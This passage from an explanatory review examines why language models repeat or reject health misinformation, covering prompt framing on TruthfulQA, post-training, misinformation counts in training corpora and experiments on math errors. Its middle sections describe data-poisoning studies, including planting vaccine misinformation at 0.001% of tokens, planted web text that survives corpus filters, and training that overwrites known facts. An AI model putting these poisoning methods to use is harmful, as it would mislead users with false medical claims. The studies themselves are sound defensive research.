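The larger weakness of the majority explanation is that the model's answer depends on how common a view is in texts that resemble the prompt, which may differ greatly from how common it is in the whole corpus.

Keep the corpus from before, with 90% mainstream texts and 10% denialist ones, and assume that each type always gives its own answer. Now suppose the user's question contains a phrase like "the AIDS establishment", which appears in one denialist text in ten but only one mainstream text in a thousand. Among texts with that phrase, the denialist share is

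$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 91.7\%$$

The corpus is the same, but the false answer now has the majority, so lowering the temperature makes it more likely. Its probability is 99.2% at a temperature of 0.5, and greedy decoding gives it every time. Other experiments would have to test whether models sort text by type of writer in this way, but their answers do depend heavily on the framing.

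Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 the same questions behind six different openings, without changing the model at all.

| Text before the question | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trivia questions and answers (standard) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Nothing | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| A chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| The start of a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
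| Instructions to a careful professor | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Answers from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The conspiracist opening contained three sample answers, including one about a cabal of satanic elites and one that recommended energy healing. None of them concerned the test questions, but the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 18.2% to 10.9%. GPT-3 listed cancer, autism and several other conditions when it was given this opening and asked what conditions aspartame causes. With the professor's instructions, it described aspartame as a sugar substitute not known to cause any health problems.

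A single question can have a similar effect. When asked for a fact that the government is lying about, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered that it is lying about the safety of vaccines. The question assumes the government is lying about something, and people who write that way often go on to name vaccines. The same model might well have given a better answer to a plain question about vaccine safety.

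The professor's instructions told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and much of the rise to 58.1% came from such replies. True and informative answers rose by only about three percentage points, less than they did when the prompt was the opening of an ordinary blog post. Careful prompting therefore made GPT-3 assert fewer falsehoods but did little to make it state the truth instead.

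### What post-training adds

In the usual method of post-training, people compare several answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters mark down the claim that vaccines cause autism, the chatbot becomes less likely to make it, no matter how often the claim appears in the pretraining data. The method depends on raters who know the truth or check it, because a rater who believed the myth would reward the wrong answer.

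Early post-trained models did better on TruthfulQA. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave more truthful answers than the original. Truthfulness also no longer fell with size among the largest InstructGPT models. WebGPT, which could also search the web, scored highest of the models tested at that stage, but still well below humans.

Anthropic's early model offers the cleanest comparison because the company tested it with and without a training step called context distillation. The developers wrote a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers, then trained the model to behave as though the prompt were always there. Without this step, larger versions of the model were less truthful than smaller ones, as with GPT-3, but with it, truthfulness improved with size among the largest versions.

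A similar gap appears in more recent models. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, base models score substantially lower than chat models that do equally well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. Because the models have similar general ability, greater knowledge is less likely to explain the gap. The team calls the remaining difference "truthful orientation" and credits it to post-training. But it did not publish the size of the gap for matched pairs of base and post-trained models, and was unsure how base models would do on written answers or on the two-option test.

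The same team reports that, even before post-training, larger models now tend to score higher than smaller ones, which reverses the earlier trend. Better filtering of the training text could explain part of this. Models could also have seen the well-known benchmark in training, since its questions and correct answers have been on the public web since 2021.

### Written rules on factual questions

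Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, Anthropic in a constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduces a February 2025 version with a part headed "Seek the truth together". There, OpenAI asks models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to default to objectivity. The blogger thezvi lists the individual rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Models should assume an objective point of view, express uncertainty, avoid factual errors and sycophancy, and be able to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

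These rules can conflict if a model mistakes a settled fact for a matter of opinion. A fair answer on whether a government should make vaccination compulsory sets out several views, but doing the same on whether vaccines cause autism would be false balance, because that question has a factual answer. The rule on uncertainty can also mislead a model, because no study can prove that an effect never occurs and the CDC's website now treats that as a reason for doubt. The rules therefore help only if the model can already recognise which kind of question it faces.

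OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which a model follows the Model Spec together with instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Most of the Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can override, and thezvi lists the rule about an objective point of view as one of them. A model could write a speech in the voice of an HIV denialist at a user's request without breaking that rule, but it should still answer a plain question about HIV accurately.

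### Does post-training teach facts or select among answers?

Post-training could make a model more truthful by teaching it facts it lacked, or by making it choose the true answer from several the base model could already give. The difference matters most for obscure claims. If developers had to teach each fact separately, a chatbot might reject the well-known myth that vaccines cause autism but accept the claim that HIV is a harmless passenger virus. If post-training instead makes the model more likely to give accurate answers in general, it should also reject false claims that no rater saw, provided the training corpus contains the truth.

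The mathematics of training on ratings favours selection. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from the version they started with. In the standard form of this method, the best possible result gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the predicted rating and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probabilities that are already there. Suppose a base model gives the true answer 20% of the time and the false one 80%, and the true answer's rating is higher by $4\beta$. Its odds rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, which takes it from 20% to 93%. If the base model had given the true answer one time in a million, the same training would leave it at about 55 in a million. Ratings work well on an answer the model sometimes gives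 already and hardly at all on one it almost never gives.

The formula applies only to training on ratings. Developers can still teach facts in post-training in other ways, such as by having the model imitate correct answers written by experts.

Context distillation provides the best experimental support for selection. Anthropic's prompt told the model how to behave, and general encouragement to be honest is unlikely to have taught it the answers to hundreds of trivia questions. Yet training on the prompt reversed the decline in TruthfulQA scores with model size. The most likely explanation is that larger models already held more of the correct answers but, without the prompt, tended to give popular but wrong ones.

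The GPT-3 prompts support this only in part. They brought out a correct answer about aspartame that the conspiracist opening suppressed, so the model had clearly learned both the correct answer and the false one. But if GPT-3 had learned the correct answers to most of the questions, the professor's instructions should have raised the share of true and informative answers by far more than three points. Perhaps it hadn't learned many of them, or perhaps a prompt is too weak to bring them out. The gains from web search in WebGPT suggest that missing knowledge was at least part of the problem.

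Researchers could test which of the two readings is right for vaccines and HIV by taking each question that a post-trained model answers correctly and sampling many answers to it from the base model. Post-training mostly selected the true answer if it is common in those samples, and must have supplied it if it hardly ever appears. On present evidence, selection probably explains most of the resistance to well-known myths, because correct accounts of vaccines and HIV are easy to find in web text and a large base model has almost certainly learned them.

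The false answers remain possible after selection. In the example above, a prompt written in a denialist's voice might lower the true answer's starting odds from one in four to 1 to 500. If the ratings again multiplied the odds by 55, the true answer's probability would rise only to about 10%. A post-trained model can therefore reject a claim when asked about it plainly, yet repeat it when the prompt makes the false answer likely enough.

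## How much misinformation training text holds, and what adding more does

Post-training can favour a true answer only if the base model has already learned it, and what a base model learns depends on its corpus. Published estimates suggest that most documents about vaccines and autism in open corpora don't support a link between the two. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for HIV denialism. Researchers have also deliberately added false text to training data. In one experiment, replacing one token in 100,000 with vaccine misinformation made a model write more harmful text. This result is puzzling because chatbots still refute vaccine myths even though the web already contains a great deal of anti-vaccine writing.

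### Counts of false medical claims

The best figures come from *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), which covers twelve disputed medical claims in three public corpora (Dolma, C4 and RedPajama). For six of these claims, the table gives the share of relevant documents that support the claim, with the estimated number of those supporting documents in brackets.

| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
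| Vaccines cause autism | 31% (46,000) | 44% (700) | 25% (19,000) |
| Ivermectin treats Covid | 30% (27,000) | no figure | 35% (7,700) |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% (330) | 4% (1) | 10% (390) |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% (5,000) | 75% (130) | 56% (3,300) |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% (7,200) | 50% (150) | 57% (1,800) |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% (330) | 95% (45) | 54% (83) |

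The autism claim has more supporting documents than any of the other eleven claims in all three corpora, but they are always a minority of the relevant documents. The 46,000 supporting documents in Dolma are 31% of the relevant ones, which implies a total of about 148,000. Of the roughly 102,000 that don't support the claim, some are presumably rebuttals, and others may mention vaccines and autism without taking a side.

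These figures fit the idea that models repeat the majority view in their training text, but vaccines are a poor test of it because most of the documents are right. Fluoride and Gerson therapy, a diet sold as a cancer cure, would be better tests. For both topics, at least half of the relevant documents in every corpus support the false claim, so a model that only followed the majority should often get these wrong. If chatbots reject these claims as reliably as they reject the myth that vaccines cause autism, something other than the number of documents on each side must explain it.

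None of the twelve claims concerns HIV. No one appears to have published a count of anti-vaccine or HIV-denialist text in FineWeb, a large corpus of filtered web pages. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a search index for finding problematic content in FineWeb, and criticises earlier research on training data for relying on small samples. An index could quickly find every page containing the words "HIV does not cause AIDS", but many of those pages would be rebuttals. Researchers would still have to classify what each page asserts to count the denialist ones.

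### Where medical text comes from

The Pile, an open training corpus of 825 gigabytes, contains a lot of medical research, including full articles and 30 million abstracts from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, according to *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023). TechSpot notes that even PubMed's articles include outdated treatments.

Newer corpora rely mostly on ordinary web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of Dolma 3, or about one document in 1,500. It may have more influence than that share suggests, because developers can repeat a trusted source several times during training.

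These figures cover all subjects, so they don't show who wrote the medical text. Common Crawl includes pages from hospitals and health agencies, as well as from activists and forums where nobody checks posts. There seems to be no published count of how much of the text on vaccines or HIV comes from each kind of source.

Reputable news sites increasingly block AI crawlers, which may also be raising the share of misinformation in training text. Fast Company Middle East describes a study of 4,000 websites in which about 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23% of reputable sites did so. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that such differences may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content. However, accurate health information also comes from research archives and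 health agencies, which may have different crawler policies.

Some people also write web pages to influence models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in the web archive Common Crawl. The network has published millions of pieces of propaganda, and DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to shape chatbots' answers. The network's subject isn't health, but anti-vaccine activists could get their text into the same archive.

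### What filters remove

Filters discard most web pages, but they don't check whether a page is accurate. Graf and colleagues tested this by adding comments to copies of real pages, without posting anything online, and running the copies through the filters behind Dolma 3. Simple rules removed pages with problems such as heavy repetition, another filter kept only English, and a classifier scored the quality of the writing. About 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% when the original comments were in place.

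After allowing for pages without comments, they estimate that 0.13% of crawled pages could carry planted text into a corpus, compared with Wikipedia's 0.067% of documents. The actual figures could be higher or lower because the estimate uses one developer's filters, and leading companies may use different ones.

Quality classifiers often learn from encyclopedic or educational writing, which denialists can imitate. Filters may still remove more false text than true text by accident, if misinformation sites tend to be badly written or repetitive. Nobody appears to have measured this for vaccines or HIV.

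Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed cruder planted text, such as repeated instructions, but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change what a model asserts.

### Vaccine misinformation at one token in 100,000

Data poisoning means adding false or harmful text to a corpus to change the model trained on it. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University ran the main experiment on vaccines and published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile mentions these topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents.

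The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, then made copies of The Pile in which these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information in one of the three fields. Models trained on these copies produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The team then lowered the dose to find the smallest amount that still had an effect. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the result for vaccines. The model trained on 100 billion tokens, and vaccine misinformation replaced 0.001% of them:

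$$100{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

That came to 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 4.8% is an increase and the 7% is the share of all answers. Neither account gives the rate for a model trained on the unaltered corpus, so it is unclear how much worse the answers became.

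The evidence at the lowest dose, 0.001%, is fairly weak. Carew gives a P value of 0.038 for the increase, so a difference at least this large would appear about four times in 100 if the false articles had no effect. The researchers also used only one training corpus. The effects at higher doses make a real effect at the lowest dose more plausible, but its size remains uncertain.

The poisoned models did about as well on five standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the normal corpus, so the benchmarks didn't detect the damage. This is unsurprising if few of the questions concern the targeted claims, just as VaxEval's overall score reveals little about vaccine misconceptions. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar result from inserting false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The model's performance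 on other biomedical tasks held up.

Prompting and instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample instructions and good responses, did not repair the poisoned models either, so the team proposed software that checks the models' output. It finds medical terms in an answer and looks up the relationship between them in a knowledge graph, a database of validated links such as those between a drug and the diseases it treats. The software flags any answer that asserts a link the graph doesn't contain.

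NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the software caught 91.9% of malicious content in a simulation. That figure is the software's sensitivity, which doesn't measure how many accurate statements it also flagged. The method should work well for a claim such as "AZT causes AIDS", which links a drug to a disease. It would probably do worse with claims about motives, such as the claim that drug companies hide deaths caused by vaccines, because a medical database doesn't record what companies conceal.

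### Overwriting facts a model already knows

Alber and colleagues put false text into the first stage of training. Misinformation can also enter later, when developers update finished models by continuing pretraining on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether false text added at this stage could replace well-known facts in a model, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible false answer, here the tiger, and wrote both versions in many styles, from forum posts to academic prose. They then trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on different mixtures of the two.

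| False share of the training text | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract describes false shares of 50–100% as "moderate" and reports that they flip over 55% of answers. In the detailed results, the figure passes 55% only when at least 90% of the text is false. The training text consisted entirely of statements of these facts, so even the lowest dose was 10% of that text, about 10,000 times the lowest dose in the vaccine experiment.

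When half the text was false, correct answers probably still slightly outnumbered wrong ones, because another 25–35% of answers were typically unclear. The most likely reason is the models' earlier training. This is mildly reassuring for vaccines, since a well-trained model would need training on a lot of false text about a subject before its answer changed.

Answers about widely known, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones. They stayed stable for long periods, then switched rapidly to the false version. When the added text was entirely false, the first visible shift came after only about 100,000 tokens. A developer who checked an updated model early could therefore find nothing wrong shortly before its answers changed.

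The false answers in this experiment were unrelated to one another, so the experiment can't show whether errors that follow from a single doctrine are easier to learn.

### Answers and the decisions built on them

A model's answer to a direct question may not show how false training text has affected its other behaviour. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight open models on 1,000 false statements for each targeted fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on matching text that named the true capital.

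They then used the models in a game where a simple program has to identify a country's capital from eight cities. The program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. Because the program always follows the same rule, its choice can change only if the model's answers do.

When asked directly, the falsely trained models favoured the false capital over the true one in 95.8–100% of comparisons. In the game, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthful copies did. The table shows four of the eight models.

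| Model | Favours false capital when asked directly | False choices in game, true training | False choices in game, false training | Correct choices in game, true training | Correct choices in game, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
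| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

The game's design explains part of the gap, since the program can correct for one wrong answer out of seven. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model's answers matched the false capital only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for truthful copies. Training on the false capitals seems to have taught the models to complete a certain kind of sentence without fully changing how they used the fact elsewhere.

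A model can also act on a false claim without endorsing it. With 500 false statements per fact, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched from the true to the false capital on 18 boards of the game, but on 12 of them it still favoured the true capital when asked directly. A chatbot might likewise deny that vaccines cause autism but give a worried parent worse advice about whether to delay a vaccination, and testing it only with questions about myths would not reveal this.

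Later training on the truth did not always repair the damage. In one set of runs, the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones, then trained the models on the correct capitals. The models ranked the correct answer higher in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but they picked the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Copies first trained on the true statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The poisoned models' answers in the game had become almost random, so this looks more like damaged knowledge than a lasting belief in the false capitals.

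The result was much better when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones: after correction, those models still picked the right city in 82.7% of games. Web text about vaccines is closer to this second case, because true and false claims appear together throughout the corpus.

### The bushfire story

The same paper includes a test with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, out of 183 who faced legal action over fire-related matters.

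Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of Qwen3.5 on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. They ran each version three times and asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts wrote of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after corrected posts and one after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 false accounts. The three runs produced five, two and eight false accounts, so the rate is uncertain, but the difference from the controls is clear.

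Only seven of the 15 gave the false number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 but kept the story about arson arrests. A search for 183 would therefore have missed more than half of them.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the false story. Passages that described "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 58.3% of responses when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but correctly described the charges never produced the false story, although 41.7% of the responses repeated the wrong number, so the models had learned the number and the story separately.

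Models could keep making wrong decisions even as they gave the false number less often. The researchers asked for the number of people charged and checked whether it exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure is 24. As training continued, replies giving exactly 183, the false number, fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions, so the posts did not cause all of these errors. Corrected posts reduced the number of wrong decisions to 48.

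Anti-vaccine claims based on VAERS also misrepresent what a real count means. If the bushfire result applies to them too, a model could fail to retain the exact count and still learn the false claim that vaccines killed many people. Removing wrong numbers from a corpus would do little to prevent that.

### Why a small planted dose can do harm

The share of misinformation already in training text may be no larger than the share Alber and colleagues planted in their experiment. If the 46,000 documents in Dolma that support the autism claim averaged 500 tokens, like the planted vaccine articles, they would contain 23 million tokens. Dolma has about three trillion, so this claim would make up about 0.0008% of it, close to the planted 0.001%. Real web pages are probably longer than 500 tokens, and other anti-vaccine claims would add to the total, but the planted share was still large compared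 with what one false claim normally gets.

The Pile already contained misinformation before the articles were planted, and the comparison models had trained on it too, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more. It can't show that the existing text is harmless. Nobody appears to have tested that by removing the anti-vaccine text from a corpus, training a new model and comparing it with one trained on the full corpus.

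What matters more than the share of the whole corpus is the share of text on the same subject. In Dolma, 0.001% of all tokens would be 30 million, or 60,000 articles of 500 tokens. Suppose all of them argued that vaccines cause autism. The supporting documents would rise from 46,000 out of 148,000 to

$$\frac{46{,}000 + 60{,}000}{148{,}000 + 60{,}000} \approx 51\%$$

Misinformation that makes up only 0.001% of the corpus could therefore turn a minority view into a narrow majority on one claim. If the same articles were spread evenly over a hundred claims, they would add only 600 documents to each and might change little. This calculation assumes that all documents are equally influential, which may not be true in real training.

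Unlike a famous myth, planted text also has no published rebuttals. Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals suggest that rebuttals matter. When they trained poisoned models further on text that didn't mention the affected countries, answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals suppressed the false answers. So adding more text isn't enough by itself, and some of it has to state the truth about the same subject.

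*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) also found a benefit from corrections. Its researchers trained four open models on a mixture in which 5% of the examples paired a false claim with a correction. On average, the models' rejection rate for new false claims rose by 30.2 percentage points. But the test used only false claims, so a model that had learned to reject every claim would have got a perfect score.

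Differences in post-training may explain some of the gap between these experiments and finished chatbots, but the evidence conflicts. Graf and colleagues trained small models from scratch on data that included text planted to favour one brand over another, such as Pfizer over Moderna. At a dose of 0.001%, the largest model's preference for the favoured brand rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. Instruction tuning shrank the difference from a clean model from 11.2 points to 2.3. But it did not repair the models trained on medical misinformation.

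The two experiments measured different things, and a mild preference between brands may be easier to remove than false medical knowledge, which can appear anywhere in a long passage. Commercial chatbots also go through training on ratings, which neither experiment appears to have tested.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. In the brand experiment, instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest dose, 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect and the largest kept less than 15%. But *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned fine-tuning data. In the game about capitals, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model changed its decisions more than several smaller models did. A leading chatbot's size therefore doesn't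 guarantee resistance, especially if false text enters late in training.

The studies also define harm differently. In Alber and colleagues' study, clinicians read generated passages without knowing which model had written them, and could mark a passage as harmful because of one bad sentence. Reis and colleagues' experts checked whether each chatbot had refuted a particular myth. A model could therefore write slightly more passages that clinicians would mark as harmful and still refute every myth it was tested on.

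Comparing the probabilities of two answers can also reveal changes that a user would not see under greedy decoding. The planted misinformation and the misinformation already on the web may therefore both have weakened the model's resistance, though neither was enough to change most plain answers.

Concentration and the lack of rebuttals seem to explain the most, and both suggest that planted text is more likely to mislead models about obscure claims than famous ones. Models may therefore be more vulnerable to HIV denialism than to the autism myth. If the corpus contains less text about a denialist claim, such as that HIV is a harmless passenger virus, the same number of planted articles would make up a larger share of the text on that claim. No published experiment appears to have added HIV denialism to a model's training text, so this prediction remains untested.

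## Models trained on contradictory answers

Whether false statements about a subject agree with one another may matter as much as how many there are. A model can learn a common rule from a thousand people who repeat one doctrine, but not from a thousand people who each make a different mistake. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on mathematics problems with both correct and false solutions. At 86 million parameters, the models somewhat preferred the correct solutions when the errors were random. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models showed no such preference at any size in the main experiments.

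The first version of the paper, from March 2026, suggested that models favour the truth because one correct rule takes less information to store than many unrelated mistakes. In the latest revision, Krestnikov withdraws claims that failed further tests and no longer presents this compression as an established cause.

### Random and coherent errors

Krestnikov trained the models from scratch, so they had learned no mathematics beforehand. The training text contained worked solutions to problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. In the main corpus, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

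Random errors differ from case to case and follow no rule. One problem might claim that 10 × 5 = 43 and another that 6 × 7 = 51, and neither mistake would help a model predict the next. Coherent errors all follow from one false rule for each kind of problem. One of Krestnikov's rules was

$$a \times b = a \times (b - 1)$$

which gives 10 × 5 = 40 and 6 × 7 = 36. A model that learns this rule can give the "right" false answer to a multiplication it has never seen.

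The main models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, and those in follow-up experiments had up to 3.08 billion. These are small for language models, but their size allowed Krestnikov to control all their training data, which nobody can do with a commercial chatbot.

### Why comparing answers in pairs misleads

A simple test counts how often a model gives the correct solution to a problem a higher probability than one false solution. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models passed this test 87.4% of the time, but a model with no preference for the truth can also do well on it.

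Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten false answers a probability of 0.05. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single false one, so it wins every pairwise comparison. But the false answers have a combined probability of 0.5, so a user who sampled answers at a temperature of 1 would get a false one half the time. If half of the training text was correct, the model has only reproduced the proportions in that text.

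Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the false ones together:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. Krestnikov could calculate it because the errors came from a program whose possible false answers could all be listed. A model that only reproduced the proportions in the main corpus would score exactly 50%, so a higher score indicates that the model favors correct answers more than their frequency alone would explain.

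With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct answer in 59.0% of comparisons, and the figure was 59.4% with a second, independent corpus. It was 77.6% when the correct answer was compared only with the error that had appeared in training. The first two results put the preference for the truth about 9 points above chance, while the comparisons with a single false answer put it about 28 or 37 points above.

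Models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus, and their shares were far below 50%. Krestnikov reports the gap between the pair score and the share at each size, which implies a share of roughly 12% for the smallest model. These low shares don't mean that small models prefer falsehoods, because a model that has learned little arithmetic gives some probability to many wrong answers, including ones it never saw, and those probabilities add up.

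The same difficulty was much worse on Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov had replaced names with others of the same type. Even models trained on the unaltered paragraphs gave the correct name a share of only 1.7% to 5.6%, because each problem had an average of 2,764 possible false versions. A share above 50% is therefore good evidence of a preference for the truth, but a low share is weak evidence against such a preference when there are many possible errors.

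### Errors that follow a rule

Coherent errors don't have this problem because each question has only one false answer. Here the correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. The slight tilt toward the false rule may partly reflect length, since the false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. A shorter text tends to have a higher probability because the model multiplies fewer token probabilities. On problems with solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%, close to even.

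The one exception came from a separate series of experiments, in which models preferred the correct answers to a set of false answers generated by a single rule. So models don't always favor false answers as much as correct ones, even when the false answers follow a consistent rule.

Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions themselves, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The 86-million-parameter models did better after training on random errors than on coherent ones.

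| Kind of problem | Correct after training on random errors | Correct after training on coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Factoring | 70.4% | 38.3% |
| Equations | 61.0% | 45.7% |

The models trained on random errors got none of the multi-step arithmetic right, probably because it requires carrying digits between steps. The difference on the other problems is large enough to matter in practice. The same amount of false text damaged the models' written answers much more when the errors followed a rule.

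A follow-up experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters tested cases with several possible false answers, where a pattern determines which one appears. For instance, a hypothetical text might use one false rule when the first number is odd and another when it is even. A model that learns the pattern can predict the error.

When the models could learn the pattern, the correct answer's share was 43% to 45%. Even then, the correct answer was more likely than the false answer the pattern selected, so a model that always chose the likelier of the two would usually be right. With the same list of false answers but no learnable pattern, the correct answer's share was about 55%. Krestnikov could not explain why the share fell below 50% with the pattern. The result suggests that predictable errors are harder to resist, but the two training texts also differed in other ways, so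 predictability may not account for the whole difference.

### When false solutions outnumber correct ones

With coherent errors, the models followed whichever system was more common. Krestnikov varied the proportions for the smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters.

| False share of the training text | Pairs in which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
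| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

When 60% of the training answers were false, the small model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, which is different from giving it a 72% probability. A model that perfectly reproduced the proportions would give the false answer a probability of 0.6 on every problem, so it would prefer the false answer in every pair. The table therefore fits a model that follows frequency imperfectly, and it shows no sign that the correct rule has an advantage of its own.

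Random errors had a different effect. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution.

| False solutions per correct one | Share if the model only reproduced the proportions | Actual share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first share is lower than 59.0% because this test included problems that the main test left out. With four errors per correct solution, the correct answer made up a fifth of the training examples but received over a third of the probability. Part of that gain came from differences in answer length, and the share was 31.4% on problems with answers of similar length. Each row also comes from only two training runs. Even so, the correct answer did better than its frequency alone would predict, whereas models favored a coherent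 false system as soon as it was more common.

### The compression explanation

A good compression program gives likely text a shorter code than unlikely text. Under the best possible code, a text with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.05 takes about 4.3. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that minimising a model's prediction loss is equivalent to minimising the length of this code.

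The principle of minimum description length extends this to the choice between theories. It favours the hypothesis $H$ that gives the smallest total of

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. Multiplication has a short rule that covers every problem. If each problem instead has one of ten equally likely random errors, recording which error occurred takes about 3.3 bits per problem, or 3,300 bits for a thousand problems. A coherent false rule avoids this cost because it takes about as much space as the true rule and also covers every problem. On this account, random errors should lose to the truth and coherent ones should not, which is roughly what Krestnikov found.

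The agreement is less impressive than it looks. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that standard training usually rewards only a good fit to the data, not simplicity. The loss therefore lacks the formula's first term. And if half of the solutions in a corpus are correct, a model that compressed the text perfectly would give correct solutions 50% of the probability, not 59%.

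Something else would have to favour the simpler rule. The model might be too small to learn the errors well, or training might tend to find simple patterns first. Both explanations are plausible, but the calculation of code lengths doesn't establish either.

Krestnikov tried to test the compression explanation directly by giving the false system more rules. For each problem, the program chose one false rule at random from a pool, so a larger pool made the false system harder to compress. If models preferred the truth because it was easier to compress, the correct answer's share should have risen as the pool grew.

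In the first version, the correct answer beat a false one in 46.6% of pairs with one false rule, 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. Krestnikov took this as support for compression. But the pair score rises even if the model only reproduces how often each answer appears in its training data. With one false rule, the true and false answers each have a probability of 0.5. With two equally common false rules, the true answer still has 0.5, but each false answer has 0.25. When the revised analysis added up the probabilities of all the false answers, the correct answer's share stayed flat or fell.

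A second experiment varied how much information it took to describe the false rules. It had the same problem, since the pair scores rose but the share did not. The experiments give some evidence that models find predictable errors harder to resist, but they don't support the more specific claim that description length determines which answer a model favors.

### Evidence against a false rule

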